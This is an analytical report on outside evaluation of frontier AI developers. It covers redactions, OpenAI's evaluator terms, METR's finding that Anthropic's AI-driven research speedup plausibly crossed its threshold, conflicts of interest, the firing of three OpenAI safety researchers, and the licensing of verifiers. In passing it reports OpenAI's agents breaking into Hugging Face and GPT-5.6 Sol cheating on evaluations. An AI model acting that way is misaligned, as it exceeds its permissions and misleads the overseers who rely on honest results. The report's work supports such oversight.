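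| METR and Redwood's pilot at OpenAI | Broad summary only, with redactions | Cannot independently disclose the redactions |
| METR's team at Anthropic | Redactions in narrow categories set in advance | Whether it thinks they were justified |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Redactions of confidential information, including evidence | How they affect its conclusions |

Allowing evaluators to disclose redactions is a large improvement. If an evaluator writes that the company removed a number her conclusion depended on, readers know to be careful. Under the terms of the summer pilot, evaluators had to keep quiet about redactions, so readers might not have suspected that anything was missing.

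Redactions can still remove the most important evidence, as they did in METR's study of Anthropic's research speed. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that this keeps happening because information a company regards as crucial intellectual property may also be what an evaluator needs to assess the risk. Letting a second evaluator, a board or a regulator read the full report is a more promising remedy than better drafting, which won't remove that conflict. Brundage and colleagues suggest such access for boards and, in some cases, regulators.

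Apollo also can't publish information it learned in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for two days. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the logs. Otherwise it would have to ask OpenAI for a formal statement. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limits Apollo's conclusions, but not what the engineer said.

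There are reasonable arguments for this rule. Employees can be wrong, and a formal statement makes the company answerable for the facts in a way that an informal remark does not. The rule could also protect employees from having casual comments published. But it works badly when interviews are most valuable, which is when an employee knows about a problem that left no clear record and the company would rather not confirm it.

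Companies can also control when findings are published. In September OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. The principles include time to fix findings before publication, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. This delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could use, but less sense for a finding that a company's argument is unsound. Publishing that finding gives nobody a way to attack anything, and customers may be relying on the argument in the meantime.

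### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that he promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems.

The November terms fall short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo may speak freely only with staff OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts its team, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who wanted to raise a concern quietly would therefore have a good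 reason not to contact Apollo.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. That seems true, since METR will be able to sample checkpoints from OpenAI's largest training run, which most outside researchers would be glad to do.

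But examining selected questions in depth does not give evaluators the access an employee has. The lack of standards is also a weak excuse, since Anthropic had published a working example a month earlier and Altman had promised to match it. OpenAI linked its programme to another commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies agreed to independent assessment of their safety controls. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI has plausibly met that commitment but not Altman's pledge, and he hopes the pilot will lead to the access Altman described.

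The missing Slack access may be important because an assessor who could read the company's messages might notice engineers worrying about a model outside her agreed scope. Without that access, she has to know what to ask about, and she has to ask someone OpenAI has approved.

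## Had Anthropic crossed its AI research threshold in 2026?

METR had an earlier team inside Anthropic, which worked from 12 August to 29 October 2026 on a separate study of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this speedup. Between February and November, the company went from arguing that the risk was very low to telling investors that it had met the threshold.

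### What counts as crossing it

The threshold concerns a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress caused by AI itself, which Anthropic defines as doubling the rate of progress. Suppose its models used to gain ten points a year on some scale of ability and now gain twenty. Anthropic has crossed the threshold if they would still gain only ten without AI's help, but not if the increase came from hiring twice as many researchers.

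The worry is that AI that helps build better AI could produce dangerous abilities before anyone has prepared for them. In the statement that ETV Bharat published, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish wrote that the speed of progress determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase. METR calls this kind of threshold an "early warning threshold", and a company can cross it even if none of its existing models is dangerous.

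In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its two thresholds for AI research with a single, higher one. Its risk report from that month was mainly about whether a model could automate research. In August, Anthropic also addressed whether research had doubled in speed. A company whose researchers had good enough AI assistants could double its research speed long before a model could automate the research.

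Whether Anthropic's research has doubled in speed depends on the speed it is compared with. In August Anthropic compared its research speed with what it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR later compared Anthropic's rate of progress with its rate in an earlier period. These comparisons give the same answer only if AI contributed nothing in the earlier period and nothing else that affects research speed has changed since.

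### A weak argument for a true conclusion

In its February report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR found, for several specific reasons, that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used the model, and METR thought the answers provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The small sample alone can be a serious problem, because if ten randomly chosen employees all say that a model can't replace a colleague, up to about a quarter of the staff could still disagree (if 26% did, the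 chance of picking ten who didn't would be 0.74¹⁰, or about 5%).

METR's more important complaint was that the argument overlooked that AI might greatly speed up research before it could automate it. Anthropic and METR spent the rest of the year trying to measure any such speedup.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of any public report since the model's release that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field of research. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had Anthropic's evidence. The lack of reports is reasonable evidence for a reviewer working months after a launch, but a company deciding whether to launch doesn't have it yet.

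METR recommended larger, more detailed surveys and measures that would give earlier signs of acceleration. It published its original review alongside an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, so readers could see what the company had first argued.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024, a clear sign of acceleration. In a July note, METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) argued that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output, assuming the new code was as good as the old and no more verbose. Others at METR disagreed. Kwa disclosed that Claude had checked the mathematics but no second person had.

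Even if Kwa was right, Anthropic hadn't necessarily crossed its threshold. A researcher who prepares twice as many experiments may still have to wait for a computer to run them, and the extra experiments may be less promising than the ones she would have chosen anyway.

On 14 August, two days after METR's study began, Anthropic published its next risk report, which covered February to July. Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because its best tests of research tasks had become too easy for its models.

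In the public version of this report, Anthropic said that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of two. The private version put the central estimate just below two and allowed that the true figure might be higher. Brinsa adds that Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, which supports the public wording. But Brinsa also reports that METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

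METR's complaint seems fair. Anthropic's public statement wasn't false, because it matched the company's best guess, but a best guess just under the threshold is far from ruling out that the threshold was crossed. In May 2025 the company applied extra safeguards against chemical and biological weapons to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold requiring them. Its private evidence about AI research in August left a similar doubt, yet it reported that the threshold had not been crossed. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration under way.

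Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an external review of the report, but Mowshowitz noted at the time, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, that it had not. METR reviewed the section on AI research as part of its larger study and published its conclusions on 5 November, twelve weeks after the report came out.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the models in use on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but it thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold by then. Both can be true because the threshold is a warning about how fast models are improving. A company might be improving its models twice as fast as before and still be some distance from one that could cause a catastrophe. But it would have less time to prepare for such a model, so the understatement could still do harm even though the risk in July was low.

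### What METR measured

METR's main study of Anthropic took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied records of test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion.

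The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR fitted one trend to the scores of Anthropic's models up to October 2025 and another to the scores since then. The second trend was 1.9 times as steep, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

This would have been difficult to establish from public models alone. Claude Mythos was a big improvement on earlier models, and a single jump can look like a faster trend. Suppose a company's score usually rises by ten points a year, and one model adds an extra nine. The score will rise by nineteen points that year, but if nothing else has changed, it will rise by only ten the next.

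METR needed results from later models to tell a jump from a lasting change, and Anthropic's newest models were unreleased. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of them, which METR called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training the first in July and the last in September or October. Their scores made a lasting change more plausible and raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, to 1.9. An outsider with only the released models could have done the same calculation correctly and still missed some of the acceleration.

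The confidence interval covers uncertainty about each model's score, but not about METR's choices in building the trend. One such choice is how far apart to place easy and hard tasks on the index. If the hardest tasks are spread further apart, recent models appear to have improved more, because only those models are solving them. When METR varied its assumptions about difficulty, its estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

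METR also got a lower figure, 1.4, when it included models from every developer. It suggested that the index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, making the later improvement look too large, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. METR warned that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 might have been unusually slow, in which case some of the apparent acceleration would be a return to normal.

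Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times as fast. This judgment covers only well-specified tasks, where it is clear whether the model has succeeded. It is based on both the index and evidence that METR could not publish.

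The team was not unanimous, and its members had not expected the result. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's assessment, explains why they had doubted it. Research usually gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, and AI progress depends heavily on computing power, so a clear acceleration would probably require a remarkable increase in something else. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's staff changed their minds in the direction they had thought unlikely, which is somewhat reassuring because people tend to examine unwelcome or surprising evidence more carefully.

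### How much of the acceleration was due to AI?

Anthropic crosses the threshold only if AI causes its overall speed to double. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not explain the acceleration. It thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. METR called this estimate subjective and very uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus about AI's share.

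The employees METR interviewed gave different accounts of the cause. One said that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that they now tried far more ideas with AI's help. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times as productive, double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

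METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. People had answered casually, with emoji, and individual employees' productivity is different from the company's rate of progress. If every employee were twelve times as productive and the company's models were improving only twice as fast, something else would have to be holding the research back.

The 80% share affects the verdict. For illustration, suppose it means that AI caused 80% of the speed Anthropic had gained since October 2025. On the benchmark estimate, the company gained 0.9 times its old speed, so AI's part would be 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. With that part alone, Anthropic would be working at 1.72 times its old speed, which is below two.

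Anthropic's August comparison was with research as it would be without AI, which gives an even lower figure. Without AI, the company would have worked at 1.18 times its old speed, because other causes added 0.18. Its actual speed, 1.9 times the old one, is about 1.6 times that. The table shows both calculations for METR's overall estimate of two and for the ends of its range.

| Overall speed, compared with the earlier period | Earlier speed plus AI's 80% of the gain | Overall speed divided by speed without AI |
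|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.23 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 1.61 |
| 2.0 | 1.80 | 1.67 |
| 3.0 | 2.60 | 2.14 |

If AI caused 80% of the gain in speed, Anthropic's overall speed would have to reach 2.25 times the old one to cross the threshold by the calculation in the middle column, or about 2.67 times by the one on the right. METR considered both speeds possible. A different share would change these results, but by the first calculation, an overall speed of 1.9 times the old one would be below the threshold of two even if AI caused all of the gain.

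These figures may be too low. Before October 2025, AI was probably already helping Anthropic's researchers a little, and both calculations ignore that help. If that help had made research 10% faster in the earlier period, the 1.61 in the table would rise to about 1.74. METR also wrote that its interviews and surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress, and it had other evidence that it couldn't publish.

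Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the study as her colleagues' work, went further than their review. Mowshowitz quotes her as saying that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already, based on her reading of the report and the company's policy. In July, Kwa had argued for a large effect on individual researchers, and his colleagues had disagreed. So METR had no single view beyond the cautious one it published.

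The public evidence therefore doesn't establish that AI had doubled Anthropic's rate of progress by October. The central figures suggest slightly less than a doubling, but they are so uncertain that Anthropic couldn't reasonably have ruled one out, either in October or, judging by its private report, in August. A policy that treated the threshold as crossed when a doubling couldn't be ruled out would have triggered months earlier than one that required proof.

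### Evidence that readers couldn't see

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic. Anthropic redacted evidence, including estimates of how much its algorithms had improved, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. METR could publish its main conclusions and point out where they depended on something it had to leave out.

METR saw no evidence that bottlenecks in computing power, data or new ideas would prevent further progress over the next twelve months, which left a significant risk that progress would accelerate further. It was not confident in this finding because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detail. Mowshowitz describes the lack of clear bottlenecks as one of the study's central conclusions, but Anthropic redacted the analysis, so readers cannot tell whether METR missed one.

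McCandlish called the redactions a trade-off that Anthropic was still weighing. He argued that the details could help other developers go faster and so increase the risks METR was worried about. That argument is strong for some of the material. If Anthropic had discovered how to train models with half the computing power, a description of the method would help a competitor a great deal but would be of little use to a reader who wanted to know whether the company had crossed its threshold. The argument is weaker for a bare number. Disclosing that Anthropic's private estimate in August was 1.9 or 1.95 would have told competitors little, but it would have shown the public that the company was close to its threshold.

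More openness might not have settled the question. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. But an outside economist or statistician might have noticed a mistake in the reasoning, or found a better way to separate the effect of AI from the effect of hiring. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

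Anthropic's agreement with METR lends the result limited support. McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and he could see everything METR had to leave out. But both relied on Anthropic's data, so if the company's records overstated how quickly its models had improved, both would probably have been misled.

### Eight days in November

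Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR finished its study. On 2 November, Anthropic filed the first amendment to its prospectus, adding a passage on how AI was speeding up its research. The company said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (Yang, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site DoNews, reports that the company had not found any current model to be over the threshold and was still assessing its data.

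On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, two variants of the same model, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). In the Mythos system card, Anthropic tentatively concluded that the model had not met the threshold. The next day, in its second amendment, Anthropic told investors that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold".

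Here are the main statements of the year in order.

| Date in 2026 | Who | Finding | What it was about |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Risk of catastrophe very low | Opus 4.6 and less capable models automating research |
| 14 August | Anthropic, publicly | Research faster, but not yet by a factor of 2 | Anthropic's research with AI's help |
| September | Anthropic, in the Opus 5.5 system card | Speedup of at least 1.5 times | The rate of progress |
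| 2 November | Anthropic | May imminently meet the threshold | Internal estimates and future models |
| 5 November | METR | Threshold plausibly crossed already | Models in use on 15 July |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Threshold not met, but uncertain | Mythos 5.2 |
| 10 November | Anthropic | Threshold met | Future models and the overall rate of progress |

METR and Anthropic eventually made similar but separate claims about the threshold. METR thought that the July models might already have crossed it. Anthropic declared the threshold met without attributing this to any model it had observed. Someone could accept either claim and reject the other.

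The filing that Zinner quotes relies on "what we expect from future models". This makes sense for an early warning, which is most useful before the danger arrives, although it is odd to count a threshold as crossed because future models are expected to cross it. By the time released models provided firm evidence, the company would have been using their successors internally for months.

However, nobody outside Anthropic can check the forecast. METR saw Anthropic's predictions for a future model during its study but couldn't publish the details. If a company can declare a threshold met based on a forecast, it can also delay the declaration by lowering the forecast. Such forecasts would be easier to trust if Anthropic published at least part of them and later reported how accurate they were.

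### What the declaration changed

The declaration ended the argument over whether Anthropic admitted to having crossed the threshold, but it did not involve withdrawing a product. The determination was not based on Mythos 5.2 or Fable 5.2, which had come out the day before the declaration.

The filing gave no obvious sign that Anthropic expected to build less. It disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, almost all for computing and infrastructure, with much of the spending stretching to 2045. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to improve its models more slowly. A company could do that and still use the computers to serve customers or do safety research, but the contracts would make a long pause expensive.

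The most important practical question is how much of its research Anthropic will hand over to Claude. METR found that AI was still mostly assisting people and could not make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described early "signs of life". In its filing of 2 November, Anthropic said it had no plan for Claude to design and build later frontier models entirely by itself, without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if that became technically possible. It was considering changing its safety policy to preserve human control.

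Such a rule could be easier for outsiders to check than a speedup. An evaluator could examine who approved a training run and whether that person understood the proposal, and would not have to estimate how fast the research would have gone without AI. The rule would still need to define "substantial" oversight, because an employee who approves hundreds of Claude's decisions a day may understand very few of them.

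On 5 November McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where the company stood against its policy and its new safety and security steps. Five days later, the company gave investors its conclusion. For the analysis to be more useful than the August report, Anthropic would need to publish its central estimate and range, the speed it compared them with, and the share it attributed to AI.

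## Can evaluators be independent of the companies they examine?

METR disputed Anthropic's August report using evidence that only Anthropic could have supplied. Most outside evaluators likewise need a developer's models and records to do their work, and they may also take its money, have friends on its staff or hope for its next contract. All of this gives them reasons to avoid offending the company, though it doesn't prove that their findings are slanted.

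### Who pays

METR doesn't charge for its risk assessments. According to METR, donations fund its work, along with a small contract to advise the European AI Office, and it has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, described an earlier, looser rule in a forum post, *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*. She wrote that METR was open to such donations if they didn't come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding.

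Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI before he proposed the four levels of audit assurance, made a different choice. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that his nonprofit, AVERI, has taken donations from employees of leading AI companies. Brundage described them as people who "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. That may well be true of these donors, but an employee who owns shares in her company also loses money if an audit damages it. METR's rule is therefore safer for an organisation that publishes verdicts on particular companies.

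ARC Prize accepts money and free computing from the companies whose models it scores, and relies on rules to limit their influence. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC Prize Verified* commits the foundation to disclosing every donor and giving sponsors no say over what it tests. Staff and board members must declare shares, advisory roles and past or pending jobs at a developer, and anyone with such an interest takes no part in decisions about testing that developer's models or publishing the results. This rule can handle a board member who owns OpenAI shares, but not a large donation to the foundation itself, because everyone who works there would then have the same interest and no one would be eligible to decide.

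Commercial evaluators need customers. Vals AI, a start-up that tests how well models do industry-specific tasks, raised $40 million in August 2026, according to CNBC (2026). The extent of such a firm's conflict of interest depends on who its customers are. A bank that pays to find out which model reads loan documents best wants an honest answer, while a developer that pays for a score to advertise wants a high one.

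Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture directly to embed staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, and test Anthropic's safeguards. Accenture also has a separate agreement to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other businesses. A harsh report on the safeguards could make those tools harder for another part of Accenture to sell. Neither company's press release addressed this possible conflict, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the worry goes beyond the fee for one report, because an auditor has to ask whether an unfavourable finding will make its business dry up.

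### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI announced its FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024 without naming OpenAI as the funder. It disclosed the funding in December, around the time OpenAI announced that its o3 model had achieved a record score on the benchmark. Epoch had not told all the mathematicians who wrote the problems that OpenAI was involved.

Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, wrote on the forum LessWrong in January 2025 that the lack of openness was a mistake. He said that until around o3's launch, Epoch's contract had barred it from revealing the funding or OpenAI's access to most of the problems, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems.

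An outsider can't check a verbal promise, but Epoch compared GPT-5.4 Pro's scores on the problems OpenAI had with its scores on those OpenAI didn't have, and found no sign that OpenAI had broken its promise. Epoch was wrong to let people rely on the benchmark without knowing about a conflict of interest, even if every score was correct.

Epoch AI's *Our funding* now lists the organization's funders and clients. The list includes two further projects with OpenAI in 2026, one of them an audit of FrontierMath's data, and work for Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. Epoch says it seeks full editorial independence when choosing partners, and it has committed to disclosing research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. It also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, which gives it a small financial interest in good news about AI.

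### Free models and four working days

METR takes no fees, but developers give it free use of their models, which it calls "significant free tokens". It uses these tokens for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so they save it money. METR has disclosed that the tokens and its work with unreleased models "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies". With more funding, it could pay to use publicly available models, but it would still need a company's consent for early access to an unreleased one.

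A developer also controls how long an evaluator gets. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test the model's biology abilities. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and ended up with four days. It disclosed this under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluation conditions. The standard says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its public release.

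The short schedule would have weakened SecureBio's evaluation even if its staff were impartial. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting nonprofit, said the companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator can refuse such terms, but the company may then launch without any outside test.

### Friends and former colleagues

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. It now has a conflict of interest policy under which it weighs "required skills and potential bias".

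An evaluation organization that hired only people with no such ties might struggle to find anyone who understands the work. Robin Bloomfield, a British safety consultant with experience of the nuclear industry, told NPR that experts' careers will probably have crossed. It would be more practical to keep an employee from reviewing her partner's team or a company that has just offered her a job, and to disclose any remaining ties.

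These relationships can also help an evaluation, but an employee takes a risk by talking, since the company under examination can fire her.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Balesni and Korbak believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators.

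In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. OpenAI let METR investigate, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. METR hired Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, as a contractor to help read the logs. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that an OpenAI vice-president wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would see too little.

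On 1 September The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made its reasoning less visible. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with Greenblatt. A week later, OpenAI fired all three.

The two sides give different reasons:

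- Korbak says that OpenAI told him, without details and with nothing in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he added that "talking to METR was my job".
- Balesni says that OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He had shared a safety proposal with Greenblatt, but says that he removed company secrets first and had permission to discuss it.
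- Wang says that OpenAI fired her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says that she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it.
- OpenAI says that all three broke clear policies on sensitive information. Its statement, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, refers to a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described, and denies that OpenAI fires people for raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) adds that, according to OpenAI, each had violated its policies more than once.

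All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being The Information's source. A company is entitled to fire someone who leaks its model designs, but OpenAI has not publicly said what any of the three disclosed, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them leaked designs. The disappearing messages may make it harder for either side to prove its case.

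Whichever account is true, the dismissals can discourage other employees, who can't tell which conversations are safe if they don't know which one led to Korbak's dismissal. The researchers therefore asked OpenAI, in a letter quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Apollo's November agreement included a list of approved contacts, which is clear but restrictive.

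The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to pull back from METR. OpenAI didn't end the relationship, and it signed a new agreement with METR in November. METR, one of OpenAI's assessors, has also hired Greenblatt, whom OpenAI's investigators suspected.

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman about the case. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that they asked what information the three had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else who talked to safety groups or oversight bodies. They requested answers by 13 November.

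### Incentives are not proof of bias

The free tokens and friendships are evidence that METR has an incentive to be lenient. Showing that it acted on that incentive would require other evidence, such as a draft that it softened after a complaint, or a pattern of gentler verdicts on the companies that give it the most.

METR has published findings that an evaluator captured by AI companies probably would not have. It criticised both of Anthropic's risk reports, and it described GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in a post that OpenAI had to approve. These findings don't rule out a subtler bias, in which METR accepts a narrow scope or doesn't press for a document because it wants to be invited back.

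METR may also have an incentive to find danger. It exists to help the world avoid losing control of AI, and donors who share that worry would have less reason to support it if the danger turned out to be small. A developer that dislikes a METR report could raise this objection as fairly as a critic can object to the free tokens METR receives.

Researchers could look for bias by having two evaluators examine the same claim, one paid by the developer and the other by someone else, and repeating this for many claims. If the evaluators paid by developers were consistently more favourable, that would be good evidence that who paid affected the findings. There are too few comparable evaluations to do this yet.

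### Private verifiers with a public licence

Some people think the government should license evaluators, so that those who are too lenient could lose their licenses. Gillian Hadfield, of Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a version of this in 2023. Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit, now promotes a similar plan.

Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* summarises Fathom's plan. The government sets standards for outcomes and licenses *independent verification organisations* to check that developers meet them. Developers that choose to take part must get a certificate from a licensed verifier, and in return they gain partial protection from certain kinds of lawsuit. A verifier that fails to ensure developers meet the standards can lose its licence. Hadfield and Clark would also let the private regulator penalise developers,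 which Fathom's plan leaves out.

This approach would let the government decide how much risk is acceptable while specialists compete to find better ways of measuring it, so officials wouldn't have to write a new test every time models improved. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, argues that verifiers without government oversight could come to depend on AI companies for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". Some lawmakers support the idea, with a bill in Congress and two new laws in California. Anthropic and OpenAI backed the California bills.

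### The credit-rating problem

Keller Scholl, an independent policy analyst, thinks the plan would produce the rubber-stamping that Freedman fears, because developers would choose their own verifiers. His main example is the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans and paid an agency to rate each bundle. If one agency wouldn't give a bundle the top rating, the bank could take it to a more compliant competitor. The government certified these agencies too, but they still gave top ratings to bundles that were much riskier than the ratings implied.

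Scholl argues that leniency was the rational choice. A strict agency lost customers at once, while the penalties for leniency came perhaps a decade later and were too small to threaten an agency's survival.

Suppose an AI developer pays its verifier $5 million a year and would leave if the verifier were strict. Over ten years, leniency is worth $50 million to the verifier. A fine like the $745,000 that Scholl says the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, had to pay would make almost no difference. If losing its licence would cost the verifier $100 million, leniency would still be profitable on average as long as the chance of losing the licence was below 50%. Governments may also hesitate to revoke a licence when there are few verifiers to take over. Scholl says governments have deliberately avoided putting large accounting firms out of business for a similar reason.

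The problem is worse for AI than for credit ratings, which people could eventually compare with how many loans went bad. A standard based on outcomes is hard to enforce when the outcome is a catastrophe that may never happen, because even a careless verifier could have a perfect record for years.

### Making leniency harder

A regulator could assign verifiers at random, so that a developer couldn't choose a lenient one. Scholl replies that this would destroy the competition that is supposed to improve the tests. That seems too strong, because the regulator could give more work to verifiers that find faults others miss. Specialisation is a bigger practical difficulty, because random assignment would change little if only two licensed organisations could test a model's knowledge of pathogens.

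Pooled funding would break the direct link between an evaluator's verdict and its fee. For example, every large developer could pay a levy into a fund that hires the evaluators. Anthropic says that money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term, and that it is paying Accenture directly because the work is urgent. Developers would still control access, however, and could limit an evaluator to four days.

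Another approach is to make verifiers liable for harm they should have foreseen. But a firm that has raised $40 million can't pay for a disaster that costs billions, so the penalty it faces stops growing once the damage exceeds what it can pay. Fathom's plan also reduces developers' liability, which gives them less reason to want a strict verifier. Insurers might help because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. Brundage expects some insurers to demand independent evaluations before they cover AI companies or businesses that rely heavily on AI. This would work better for ordinary losses than for disasters too large to insure.

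Public inspectors could check the verifiers' work by redoing a random sample of it. If they redo the work behind one certificate in ten, a verifier that wrongly certifies ten models has about a 65% chance of having at least one of them rechecked (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The inspectors wouldn't depend on the developer for fees, but they would need the power to see the same evidence and enough skill to recognise a bad evaluation.

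### A few dozen organisations

Freedman estimates that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. METR, one of the best known, has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and Vals AI has about 30. Three dozen organisations the size of METR would have fewer than 1,800 people in total to examine every developer, while each leading company employs thousands.

Funding for evaluators is growing quickly. In August METR announced commitments of about $71 million over six months, more than five times what it received in donations in all of 2024. That is still tiny compared with the tens of billions that the leading developers have raised. AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for a staff of 14. Evaluators also compete with developers for the same experts, and Barnes wrote that rising pay at AI companies made recruiting harder.

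An evaluator doesn't need as many people as the company it examines, because it can concentrate on a few important claims, but it does need enough to follow up on what it finds. METR assigned two employees and a contractor to the Hugging Face investigation, which involved hundreds of agents, and described the work as "brief" in its report. A larger team could have read more of the logs. Extra people would have helped SecureBio less, because some biology tests, such as a laboratory trial with novices, take weeks no matter how many people run them.

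## Who has legal authority to check or overrule a developer?

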